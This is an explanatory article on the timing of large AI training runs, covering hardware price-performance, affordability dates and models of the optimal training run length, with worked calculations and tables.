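# When large AI projects start, and how their timing depends on the price and supply of hardware

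## What a start date is and what makes hardware affordable

A training run is the continuous computation that fits an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. The largest runs occupy a hundred thousand chips or more for months. Because chips improve from year to year, a developer can start a run now or wait and do the same computation later for less money. But waiting delays the model, and a competitor may publish first. Researchers have modeled this choice, and forecasters can use much the same arithmetic to estimate when anyone will be able to pay for a computation of a given size.

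A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and a chip's speed is the number it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts price-performance, adjusted for inflation, for the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use to train AI models.

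A developer who waits also gets better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation current methods need to reach a given level of performance. If a new technique matches last year's performance with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a run of 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP in last year's terms. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 each year (90% interval: 2 to 6), much faster than chips improve.

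Some published prices combine the effects of better chips, better methods and competition. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That figure is for running finished models, and it reflects all three effects. Treating it as a rate of hardware improvement would greatly overstate how fast training hardware gets cheaper.

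### Five dates for one project

People who date a large AI project may mean any of five days, and years can separate the earliest from the latest.

The first of the five possible start dates, when somebody commits the money, is the vaguest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* defines lead time as the time from planning a model to deploying it, but notes that the term is tricky to define precisely. Next, the developer orders chips, which largely settles what it will pay and which generation of hardware it will use. An order of tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year to arrive.

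Then someone switches on the cluster, a large group of chips wired together to work as one machine. Even this date is not definite. Epoch AI tracks large American data centres through satellite images and permits, and by default assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. In their announcements, some companies count a site as operational when it draws power, others when the computers come online. A very large site also opens in stages. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

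The fourth date is the run start, when the main training run begins. Models of the best time to start are about this date. The last date is when the developer publishes the trained model.

Public data on AI models usually include only the publication date. Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models has a publication date for 3,718 of them, the training time for 558 and the number of chips for 860. It has no field for the date of the run start, the chip order or the funding decision. Some of the publication dates are approximate. Epoch enters the 15th when it knows only the month, and 1 July when it knows only the year. To estimate when a run started, an analyst has to take the publication date and subtract the training time, if it was reported, and a guess at how long the finished model spent in testing.

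Suppose a developer orders chips in January, starts its training run in August and publishes the following February. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, a dollar buys about 38% more computing speed at publication than it did at the time of the order. Someone who used hardware prices from the month of publication would therefore think the project's chips were cheaper than they were.

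A delay between acquiring chips and using them also costs money. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses separate dates for acquiring hardware and starting the training run in its cost formula, and depreciates the hardware as newer chips overtake it. Under its assumptions, chips acquired a year before a run starts have lost about 28% of their value by then.

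### The size of a run

Four quantities determine how much computation a run performs:

training computation = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Suppose that the run achieves 40% of that speed and lasts 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

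100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to the scale of a real project. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 17 February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. xAI used a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists the training run of Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The 40% is the share of the manufacturer's quoted peak speed that chips reach in a real run, where they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, so the right peak speed to use is the one for the number format that the developer used.

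The result can be checked against an independent estimate based on the model's size and training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a small chunk of text), if each token is used once. Llama 2-70B, which Meta published in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported the chip-hours, from which Epoch AI estimates about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth.

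Few frontier models (those among the largest by training computation when published) come with that much information. For GPT-4, Epoch relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. It classes such estimates as "Speculative", meaning the true figure may be about 31 times higher or lower. Trends across dozens of models can be reliable despite errors of that size, but a claim about when one particular run started or what it cost may not be.

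### Where the growth comes from

Training computation for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still reported the same rate in November 2026. Growth across all notable models since 2010 has been slightly slower, at 4.4x to 4.7x a year.

Measuring each term of the identity is one way to explain such growth. In Epoch AI's decomposition, which covers the largest models since 2018, chip speed grew by 1.41x a year, the number of chips by 1.69x and the duration of runs by 1.53x. Total computation in that sample grew by about 4.2x a year. The three rates multiply to only about 3.6x because developers do not report every quantity for every model. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, duration for a third and chip speed for the rest.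 The share of peak speed achieved adds little. It may have risen by 1.1x a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

This split does not isolate the effect of cheaper hardware, because a chip can be faster simply by being bigger and more expensive. To bring in money, replace the number of chips and their speed with the dollars spent on the cluster multiplied by price-performance:

training computation = spending on the cluster × price-performance × share of speed achieved × duration

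The usual estimate of growth in price-performance is 1.35x a year (interval 1.25x to 1.47x), from Epoch AI's catalogue of AI hardware. Epoch has since estimated growth of 1.49x a year (interval 1.36x to 1.66x), based on how much computing speed the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The ranges overlap, so the difference may not mean that progress has sped up. The newer series is also short and uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

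Epoch estimates that, for the largest language models since 2020, computation has grown by 5x and the duration of runs by 1.4x. The rest of the growth in computation has to come from spending. The percentages are shares of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth | If price-performance grows 1.35x a year | If it grows 1.49x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.35x (19%) | 1.49x (25%) |
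| Longer runs | 1.4x (21%) | 1.4x (21%) |
| Spending on the cluster | 2.6x (60%) | 2.4x (54%) |

On either figure, most of the growth comes from developers spending more. The implied growth in spending agrees well with direct evidence from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated from purchase prices that the cost of buying the hardware behind frontier models rose 2.5x a year, although their data end in 2023.

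*Trends in AI* reports a higher figure for the growth of training costs, 3.5x a year. This is consistent with the lower figure if the cost covers only the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up. A longer run uses up more, so the 3.5x already includes the effect of longer runs, and multiplying it by either rate of price-performance improvement again gives roughly 5x.

### Cheap enough, and there to buy

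Hardware is affordable if the developer's budget covers a computation of the desired size. It is available if the developer can get enough chips, memory, power and buildings at the going price by the date it needs them. Hardware can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Large AI projects have become more affordable as the price of computing has fallen over the long term. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the P100, which went on sale in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 provides about 37 times more computing per dollar. A cluster that would have required $37 million of P100s can therefore be built with about $1 million of GB300s.

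Meta's AI Research SuperCluster shows how availability can limit a buyer who has the money. Meta wanted to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and could pay for them, but the expansion had a lead time of six months, Epoch AI reports. Changes in price-performance would not have shown this. Epoch's price series uses one representative price for most chips throughout, so it would also miss a shortage that raised prices for late buyers. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 describes demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply.

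The chip that looks cheapest for its performance may not be for sale. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but that figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google built the chip mainly to use itself and to rent out, so an outside developer could not simply buy a cluster at that price.

### No date without a budget

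Suppose that a developer wants the run worked out above, the one with 100,000 H100s. At the H100's 2025 price of about $26,000 the chips alone cost $2.6 billion. A buyer who could get GB300s at the end of 2025 would have needed about $1.1 billion for the same total speed. When does this become affordable? The falling price cannot answer that by itself, because the cost passes through every level on its way down. Someone has to say how much the developer will spend. The affordability date, the first date on which the computation costs no more than a stated budget, then follows from

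years to wait = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of price-performance)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from $1.1 billion at the end of 2025, with the duration and the share of speed achieved held fixed, the approximate dates are:

| Budget for chips (2025 dollars) | Price-performance grows 1.35x a year | Price-performance grows 1.49x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | end of 2025 | end of 2025 |
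| $300 million | 2030 | 2029 |
| $100 million | 2034 | 2032 |
| $10 million | 2041 | 2037 |

The date depends far more on the budget than on which of the two growth rates is used. The table also assumes a fixed budget, but budgets have grown. If the developer with $100 million could raise its spending by 2.5x a year, it would reach its affordability date in about two years instead of eight. These figures exclude servers, networking and electricity. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, AI chips make up only 44% of the cost of hardware and energy on average, so a budget for the whole cluster would have to be more than twice as large.

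The date when a project becomes affordable also depends on whether the budget must cover buying the hardware or only using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run itself cost $40 million in energy and lost hardware value, since the chips were still useful afterwards. The larger figure applies to a company that must buy a cluster from scratch, and the smaller to one that already has a cluster and other work to keep it busy. The figures differ by a factor of 20, and if hardware becomes 1.35x cheaper each year, it takes ten years to become 20 times cheaper. Two forecasters who agree on every price and growth rate could therefore put the affordability date a decade apart if one budgets for the purchase and the other for the run.

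## Models of the best time to start

A developer that has settled its budget still has to decide when to spend it. Waiting would get it better chips but lose time, and two simple models describe this tradeoff. In the fixed-job model, the developer wants to finish a computation of known size as soon as possible. In the fixed-deadline model, it wants to do as much computation as it can by a set date.

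### Finishing a fixed job soonest

The fixed-job model comes from astronomy. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) assumed that the computing speed a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. It calls waiting "slacking" and, according to a footnote, took two days to write.

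Let N be the number of months that the job would take on a computer bought today, and s the number of months that the buyer waits. A computer bought after s months is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the number of months until the job is finished is

finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the run, by a lot at first and then by less and less. The finish time is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to s is zero:

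1 − N × (ln 2 ÷ 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 0

The quantity 18 ÷ ln 2 is about 26 months. It is the time in which computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of e (about 2.718), and Gottbrath and colleagues call it the critical timescale. Solving for s gives

best wait = 26 × ln(N ÷ 26)

For a job that would take less than 26 months today, the formula gives a negative wait, so the buyer should start right away. If the job would take longer, the buyer should wait for the time the formula gives, and the run will then take 26 months regardless of the job's size.

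If a job would take 41.2 months on today's computers, the buyer finishes soonest by waiting 12 months to start. The run then takes 26 months, and the job finishes about 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once. The buyer could wait about 26 months and still finish no later than by starting immediately.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, derived the same result for scientists who simulate molecules. He modeled a race between a group that starts now and a competitor that waits for a faster computer, and found a critical time of 2.17 years, again 26 months. He stressed that the job's length means calendar time, not total processor time. This matters a great deal for AI, where developers can spread a run over many chips. The run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP worked out earlier takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s but would take about ten years on 2,500, so only the buyer with 2,500 chips has a reason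 to wait.

AI chips also improve more slowly than Gottbrath and colleagues assumed. A doubling every 18 months is growth of about 1.59x a year, while Epoch AI's usual estimate for price-performance is 1.35x. At that rate the critical time is 12 ÷ ln 1.35, or about 40 months. For the buyer with the ten-year job, the options look like this:

| Wait (months) | Length of the run (months) | Finish (months from now) |
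|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 89 | 101 |
| 24 | 66 | 90 |
| 44 (best) | 40 | 84 |
| 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 84 | 15 | 99 |

The best wait is about 44 months, which saves three years. The finish time changes little near that point, so precise timing matters much less than avoiding very short or very long waits. A buyer that waits only 24 months finishes six months later than one that waits 44 months, and a buyer that waits 60 months finishes three months later.

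*Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), which describes a home-built cluster for studying the vibrations of stars, cites the 26-month rule but adds that buyers should budget their time as well as their money. Some hardware will always fail, and the cluster's builders had learned that replacing cheap parts took more time than the parts were worth. They recommended fewer, better machines, even at a slightly higher price. The formula omits this repair work because it counts only the time the computation takes.

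### Doing the most by a deadline

AI developers rarely have a job of fixed size. More often they want the best model they can get by some date. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modeled this case for Epoch AI. Suppose that the developer must finish by a date T and spends a fixed sum on chips on the day S when the run starts. Price-performance on that day is H(S), and it grows at a continuous rate g:

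H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)

A continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 1.35x a year corresponds to g = ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30. These rates are convenient because when quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add.

The computation that each dollar yields by the deadline is speed multiplied by time:

F = H(S) × (T − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to S is

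H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The optimal run length, meaning the duration of a run that starts at the best moment, is therefore 1/g. The deadline itself has dropped out. A developer with a deadline in 2030 and another with a deadline in 2035 should train for equally long and start five years apart. (If the deadline is less than 1/g away, the developer should start at once.)

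If chips get 1.35 times as fast each year, 1/g is 40 months. A developer with five years until its deadline should therefore wait 20 months. Its chips would be about 1.65 times as fast but would run for only two-thirds of the time, so it would get about 10% more computation than if it had started immediately.

Forty months is also the critical time in the fixed-job model. Let g now be the monthly rate at which chips get faster. If a developer waits one more month before starting a run of L months, the same work takes about g × L fewer months. This saves more than the month spent waiting only if L is longer than 1/g. The same condition applies whether the developer wants to finish a given amount of work sooner or do more work by a given date, so both models have the same turning point. The models differ in why a run might be shorter than 1/g. A fixed job may require little computation, but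 a developer with a deadline can always use more, so its run is that short only when the deadline is close.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

In the model so far, only the chips improve. Sevilla and colleagues used a price-performance doubling time of 2.46 years, which gives a continuous growth rate of 0.281 per year and an optimal run length of 3.6 years. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which tests the model on data, gives this limit as 42.6 months.

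Training methods improve as well. The model assumes that a run keeps the methods it started with, so a later run has a larger multiplier on every operation it performs. The quantity to maximize is now effective compute, and the growth rates of price-performance and algorithmic efficiency add up. Writing h for the first and a for the second:

optimal run length = 1 ÷ (h + a)

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from an older measurement in computer vision, which found a 44-fold improvement over seven years. That is a continuous rate of 0.541 per year, or growth of about 1.7x a year. Adding the rate of hardware progress gives 0.822, which shortens the optimal run from 3.6 years to 1.2 years.

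Budgets grow too. A developer that can spend more next year than this year has another reason to wait, if it must buy all its chips at the start. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computation in large training runs was growing at a continuous rate of 1.31. They subtracted the 0.281 that came from better hardware and attributed the remaining 1.03, equivalent to 2.8x a year, to rising budgets. (Some of it came from longer runs, but they judged this effect to be small.) With b for budget growth and no improvement in methods:

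optimal run length = 1 ÷ (h + b) = 9.1 months

With chips, methods and budgets all improving, the rates sum to 1.85:

optimal run length = 1 ÷ (h + a + b) = 6.5 months

Budgets grow much faster than chips improve, so adding budget growth to the hardware-only case shortens the optimal run far more than adding better methods does. But this effect assumes that money arriving after the start cannot help the run, which may not be true for large developers.

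### Adding chips during the run

A developer can save a half-trained model, stop, and resume on a larger or newer cluster. Suppose that it can do this freely, which is an idealized form of hardware swapping. It spends its whole available budget B(S) at the start, then spends new money on the best chips available as the money comes in. The computation by the deadline now has two parts:

F = H(S) × B(S) × (T − S) + computation from chips bought after S

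If the developer delays the start a little, the first part changes in proportion to (h + b)(T − S) − 1. The budget term b appears because the initial purchase is larger. But the second part shrinks in proportion to b(T − S), because the money that would have paid for the next additions has gone into the initial purchase instead. The two terms cancel and leave

h(T − S) − 1 = 0

The optimal run length is 1/h, or 3.6 years, the same as with a fixed budget. If the developer can spend next year's money on a run that has already started, it has no reason to wait for that money before starting. It still has a reason to wait for better chips, because money spent on today's chips can't be used to buy better ones later.

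Better methods complicate this because, unlike new chips, they often cannot be added to a training run that has already started. For example, OpenAI's engineers kept changing a system that played the video game Dota 2 while it trained, then trained a new one from scratch with the final setup. The new system needed only about 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the old one.

If methods stay fixed from the start while chips do not, every chip added later also runs on the old methods. In May 2026 Epoch AI added this case to *The longest training run*. The optimal run length L is the solution of

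h × L × (1 + a ÷ (b + h)) + (a × b ÷ (b + h)²) × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

which has no closed form but is easy to solve numerically. With the rates above, L is 10.2 months.

L depends on budget growth here. If b is zero, the equation reduces to the earlier formula for chips and methods, and L is 1.2 years. Raising b to 1.03 reduces L to 10.2 months, even though the developer can spend the new money at any time. This happens because when budgets grow quickly, most of the computation comes late in the run, from chips bought with later money, and all of it uses methods that are by then out of date.

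Some figures in the prose of *The longest training run* do not match its table, which is correct. Epoch AI corrected the case with chips and budgets in September 2022 and the case with all three improvements in June 2023. Between those corrections, the calculation for all three improvements still used a budget growth rate of 3.84 instead of 1.03, which gave about 2.5 months instead of 6.5. The paper's introduction still gives the limit without hardware upgrades as less than 3 months, and its conclusion gives a range that begins at 2.5 months. Both also give 1.2 years as the shortest limit with hardware swapping, although the case added in 2026 gives 10.2 months.

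### The same formulas with newer rates

By 2025 Epoch AI had better estimates of the inputs. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, redid the calculation with algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x. The continuous rates are 1.10 and 0.30:

1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

They also carried the uncertainty in both rates through the formula and obtained an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Almost all of the change from the earlier 1.2 years comes from the higher estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, since the hardware rate barely changed.

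The table below shows how the newer rates affect the six cases. In the last column, budget growth stays at 1.03. The 8.6 months in that column is Epoch's own figure, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

| What improves while the developer waits | Optimal run length, 2022 rates | Optimal run length, 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
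| Chips and budget, no swapping | 9.1 months | 9.0 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, no swapping | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Chips and budget, with swapping | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips, methods and budget, with swapping | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |

Epoch AI left budget growth out of its main 2025 result, reasoning that developers can probably add new chips to a run in progress. That reasoning works when only chips improve. But if methods are fixed at the start, it leads to the last row of the table, where the answer is 6.6 months instead of 8.6. Epoch didn't publish the equation for this case until a year later.

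The exact rate of budget growth has little effect on the 6.6 months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. These figures cover all computing, including running finished models for customers, so the budget for a single training run may grow at a different rate. The 6.6 months would fall to about 6.2 if budgets grew 4x a year, and rise to about 6.8 if they grew 2.6x, the growth in cluster spending implied by the breakdown of training computation above.

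### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress affects the result much more, and researchers disagree about it more. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Some other estimates are below 3x.

Several estimates are close to the 3x that Epoch used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares two kinds of measurement. One uses 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and finds that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is 2.7x a year. The other starts from the falling price of running openly available models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and arrives at 3.22x (90% interval 1.54x to 6.75x). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4x a year. Rates between 2.7x and 4x give optimal run lengths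 of 9.3 to 7.1 months when chips and methods both improve. Some of the evidence is old, which makes the agreement less impressive. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2x to 6x.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a more recent set of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated the improvement in methods across the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. The shared improvement was 7.5x between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. Differences between models can be much larger than a year of progress. After accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.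 A developer deciding when to start cares how efficient its own next training methods will be, and the average for the field is only a rough guide to that.

Higher estimates tend to come from broader measures of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To estimate how much capability rises with computation when methods stay the same, they used families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with the same recipe. They attributed any further improvement in frontier models to better methods. Their central estimate was 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of family. The estimate is 4x with the Llama 2 models and 20x with Llama 3.1. The optimal run length is 7.1 months at 4x and 3.6 months at 20x.

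Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10x a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next. The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It tracked the least computation that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. The median rate of progress was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 60x. The paper's overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A few models that used unusually large amounts of computation could have inflated the average, but the author replied in a discussion of the paper that capability levels without those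 models still gave rates of 16x to 26x.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studied a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Compared with the original 2019 version of such a model, the records showed gains of 1.6x a year with the data and model size held fixed, and about 2.2x with better data and better use of data included. Gundlach notes that competitors may have found tricks that work only on this small task. The competition also cannot measure the benefit of methods that help only in large runs.

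The table applies these rates to the two cases that matter most here. Price-performance grows 1.35x a year, and in the last column the budget grows 1.03x a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Chips and methods (months) | Chips, methods and budget, with swapping (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| 2.2x | Gundlach, with better data | 11.0 | 8.2 |
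| 3x | Epoch AI, 2025 input | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 20x | MIRI, overall expectation | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The run length depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, so raising the estimated gain twentyfold, from 3x to 60x, shortens the run only to about a third of its length. The limit on run length could still be anywhere from under three months to well over a year.

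Not all of these rates belong in the formula, which depends on how much better the methods of the main run will be if the developer starts it later. MIRI measured catch-up progress, the rate at which developers learn to reproduce a capability that somebody has already achieved. Developers can do this partly by training small models on the output of larger ones. The developer of the largest model yet has no larger model to learn from, so it should expect to gain less by waiting.

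Epoch's 10x figure includes improvements in post-training, the further training that turns the model from the main run into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length. A developer can apply next year's post-training to a model whose main run starts today, so these improvements give little reason to delay the main run.

Evidence also suggests that some measured progress comes from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. In one comparison that Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) that the paper measured at the scale of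 2023's models. If this is right, the field was largely running the same methods on more computation while it appeared to find better methods every year. A developer gets that benefit by making its run larger, regardless of when it starts.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the case for such a bias toward large runs conclusive. Ho is more cautious, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the authors extrapolated by five orders of magnitude. His essay puts the resulting estimate at 2.23x a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, which would make the optimal run length about 11 months when chips and methods improve. All three considerations suggest using a lower rate than the headline estimates for this decision. The 8.6-month figure therefore looks more reasonable than the 4.6 months that follow from 10x a year, though nobody has measured the relevant rate directly.

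### What the optimal run length limits

These models give an upper bound on useful run length, but do not predict how long a typical run will last. If a run exceeds the bound, its developer could have had more effective compute by the same date, for the same money, by starting later.

The best length for a run is 1/g, since both longer and shorter runs fall behind. Sevilla and colleagues nevertheless treat it as an upper bound because most of what they left out favors shorter runs. A developer that does not know how fast chips or methods will improve has reason to avoid tying up its money for long. Large clusters also break down. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 machines, failures kept it from training for more than one or two days at a time. The formulas also assume that chips improve smoothly, that the developer buys them rather than renting, and that rivals will outdo a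 badly timed run.

Stopping short of the optimum is also cheap. In the fixed-deadline model with a fixed budget, a run of length L achieves this share of the best possible effective compute:

share = gL × e^(1 − gL)

A run half as long as the optimum achieves 82% of the maximum, and one twice as long achieves 74%. If the optimum is 8.6 months, a 90-day run achieves about two-thirds of the maximum, and a developer might accept that loss to keep its chips free for other work.

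The bound would also rise if progress slowed. If methods stopped improving but chips kept improving by 1.35x a year, the optimal run length would go back up to 3.3 years.

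## What the models leave out: chip generations, renting and rivals

The models leave out that chips improve in steps, stay useful after a run and can be rented, and that a rival may publish first. Accounting for these factors makes the best start date later in some cases and earlier in others.

### Chips arrive in steps

New AI chips come out roughly every one to two years. A developer that waits between releases gets much the same hardware, so the value of waiting depends on whether a better chip will arrive soon enough to make up for the lost time.

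Let D be the number of months until the deadline, w the number of months until the new chip is available, and k the number of times more computing speed it gives per dollar. If the developer starts now, the computation it completes is proportional to D. If it waits, the computation is proportional to k × (D − w). Waiting is better when

k × (D − w) > D

which rearranges to

w < D × (1 − 1/k)

A developer with six months until its deadline gets more computing done by waiting for a chip twice as fast only if the wait is shorter than three months. With a wait of exactly three months, it would run chips twice as fast for half the time and do the same amount of computing. The table lists the longest worthwhile wait in other cases.

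| Months until the deadline | Chip 1.35 times as good | Chip 2 times as good | Chip 3 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 months | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 6 | 1.6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 12 | 3.1 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 24 | 6.2 months | 12 months | 16 months |

If a chip twice as good came out every two years, a developer with six months left would have reason to wait only during the last three months before a release, or an eighth of the time. Otherwise it should start at once. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* makes this objection to the fixed-deadline model. Most runs are too short to overlap with a chip release, so most developers do not have to trade run length against chip quality. (Many also train on chips that are years old.)

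In a footnote, Sevilla and colleagues expected stepwise chip improvements to change the optimal run length by only a few months. The arithmetic mostly supports this when only chips improve. If chips become 1.35 times as good once a year, the best run lasts between 34 and 46 months, depending on when the deadline falls relative to a release, compared with 40 months under smooth progress. With a release every two years and the same average growth, the range widens to 29 to 53 months.

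A few months matter much more once methods improve too, because the best run under smooth progress then lasts only 8.6 months. Between chip releases only the methods improve, so at 3x a year a run should last at most 10.9 months. If a new chip is due shortly before the deadline, the developer should wait for it if at least about three months will remain after its release. With releases every two years and no change of hardware during a run, the best run can therefore last anywhere from 3 to 11 months.

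The rule also requires the developer to know when the chip will arrive. *Empirical Evidence* reports that people associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available language models, said large jumps in hardware are too hard to forecast for researchers to plan around. Suppose the deadline is six months away and a chip twice as good is due in two months. Waiting should yield a third more computation than starting at once. If the chip then arrives two months late, the developer ends up with a third less. An even chance of such a delay would cancel the expected gain.

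Economists have studied the same problem for other kinds of equipment. *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that expects a series of improvements and keeps revising its estimate of when the next one will come. The firm buys the best technology available once its own has fallen far enough behind. If no improvement appears for a long time, it may buy technology it had earlier passed over. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research, reports that in the same model the announcement of a new discovery can delay purchases of the current technology. A chipmaker that announces its next generation early could likewise delay AI developers' purchases.

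There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, studied printed circuit board manufacturers deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. Uncertainty about further progress in the technology made them less likely to adopt the version then on sale.

### Chips outlast the run

The fixed-deadline model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, but the developer can afterwards use them to train another model or serve customers, rent them out, or sell them. A short run uses up only a little of the chips' value, so buying them close to the deadline is less wasteful than the model implies.

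The size of this effect depends on how much value the developer recovers. Suppose that chips lose value at a continuous rate δ, and that after a run of length L the developer recovers a share r of what they are then worth. The computation it gets per dollar of net cost is proportional to

L × e^(−gL) ÷ (1 − r × e^(−δL))

When r = 0, this is the original model. The table is for a case where price-performance grows 1.35x a year, methods don't change, and chips lose 28% of their value in a year, the rate that follows from Cottier and colleagues' assumptions.

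| Share of remaining value recovered | Optimal run length |
|---|---|
| None | 40 months |
| 50% | 31 months |
| 80% | 21 months |
| 90% | 16 months |
| All | As short as possible |

A developer that sells its chips will not recover everything. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that computers resell for well below their purchase price even when new. But a developer that always has other work for its chips never needs to sell them, and its position may be close to the last row. (If its chips would otherwise stand idle, it should start right away, because waiting saves it nothing on hardware.)

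A developer that rents chips pays by the chip-hour, so 100,000 chips for 90 days cost the same as 300,000 chips for 30 days. The shorter run can start 60 days later and still meet the deadline. Over those 60 days, at the rates used above, the computation a dollar buys grows by about 5%, and better methods make each operation worth about 20% more. By this logic, the developer should wait until the last possible moment and then rent an enormous number of the newest chips.

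In practice, a developer can shorten training only so much by adding chips. Training proceeds in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Extra chips let the developer process more data per step, but beyond some point the additional data improves the model very little, and the chips spend more of their time exchanging results.

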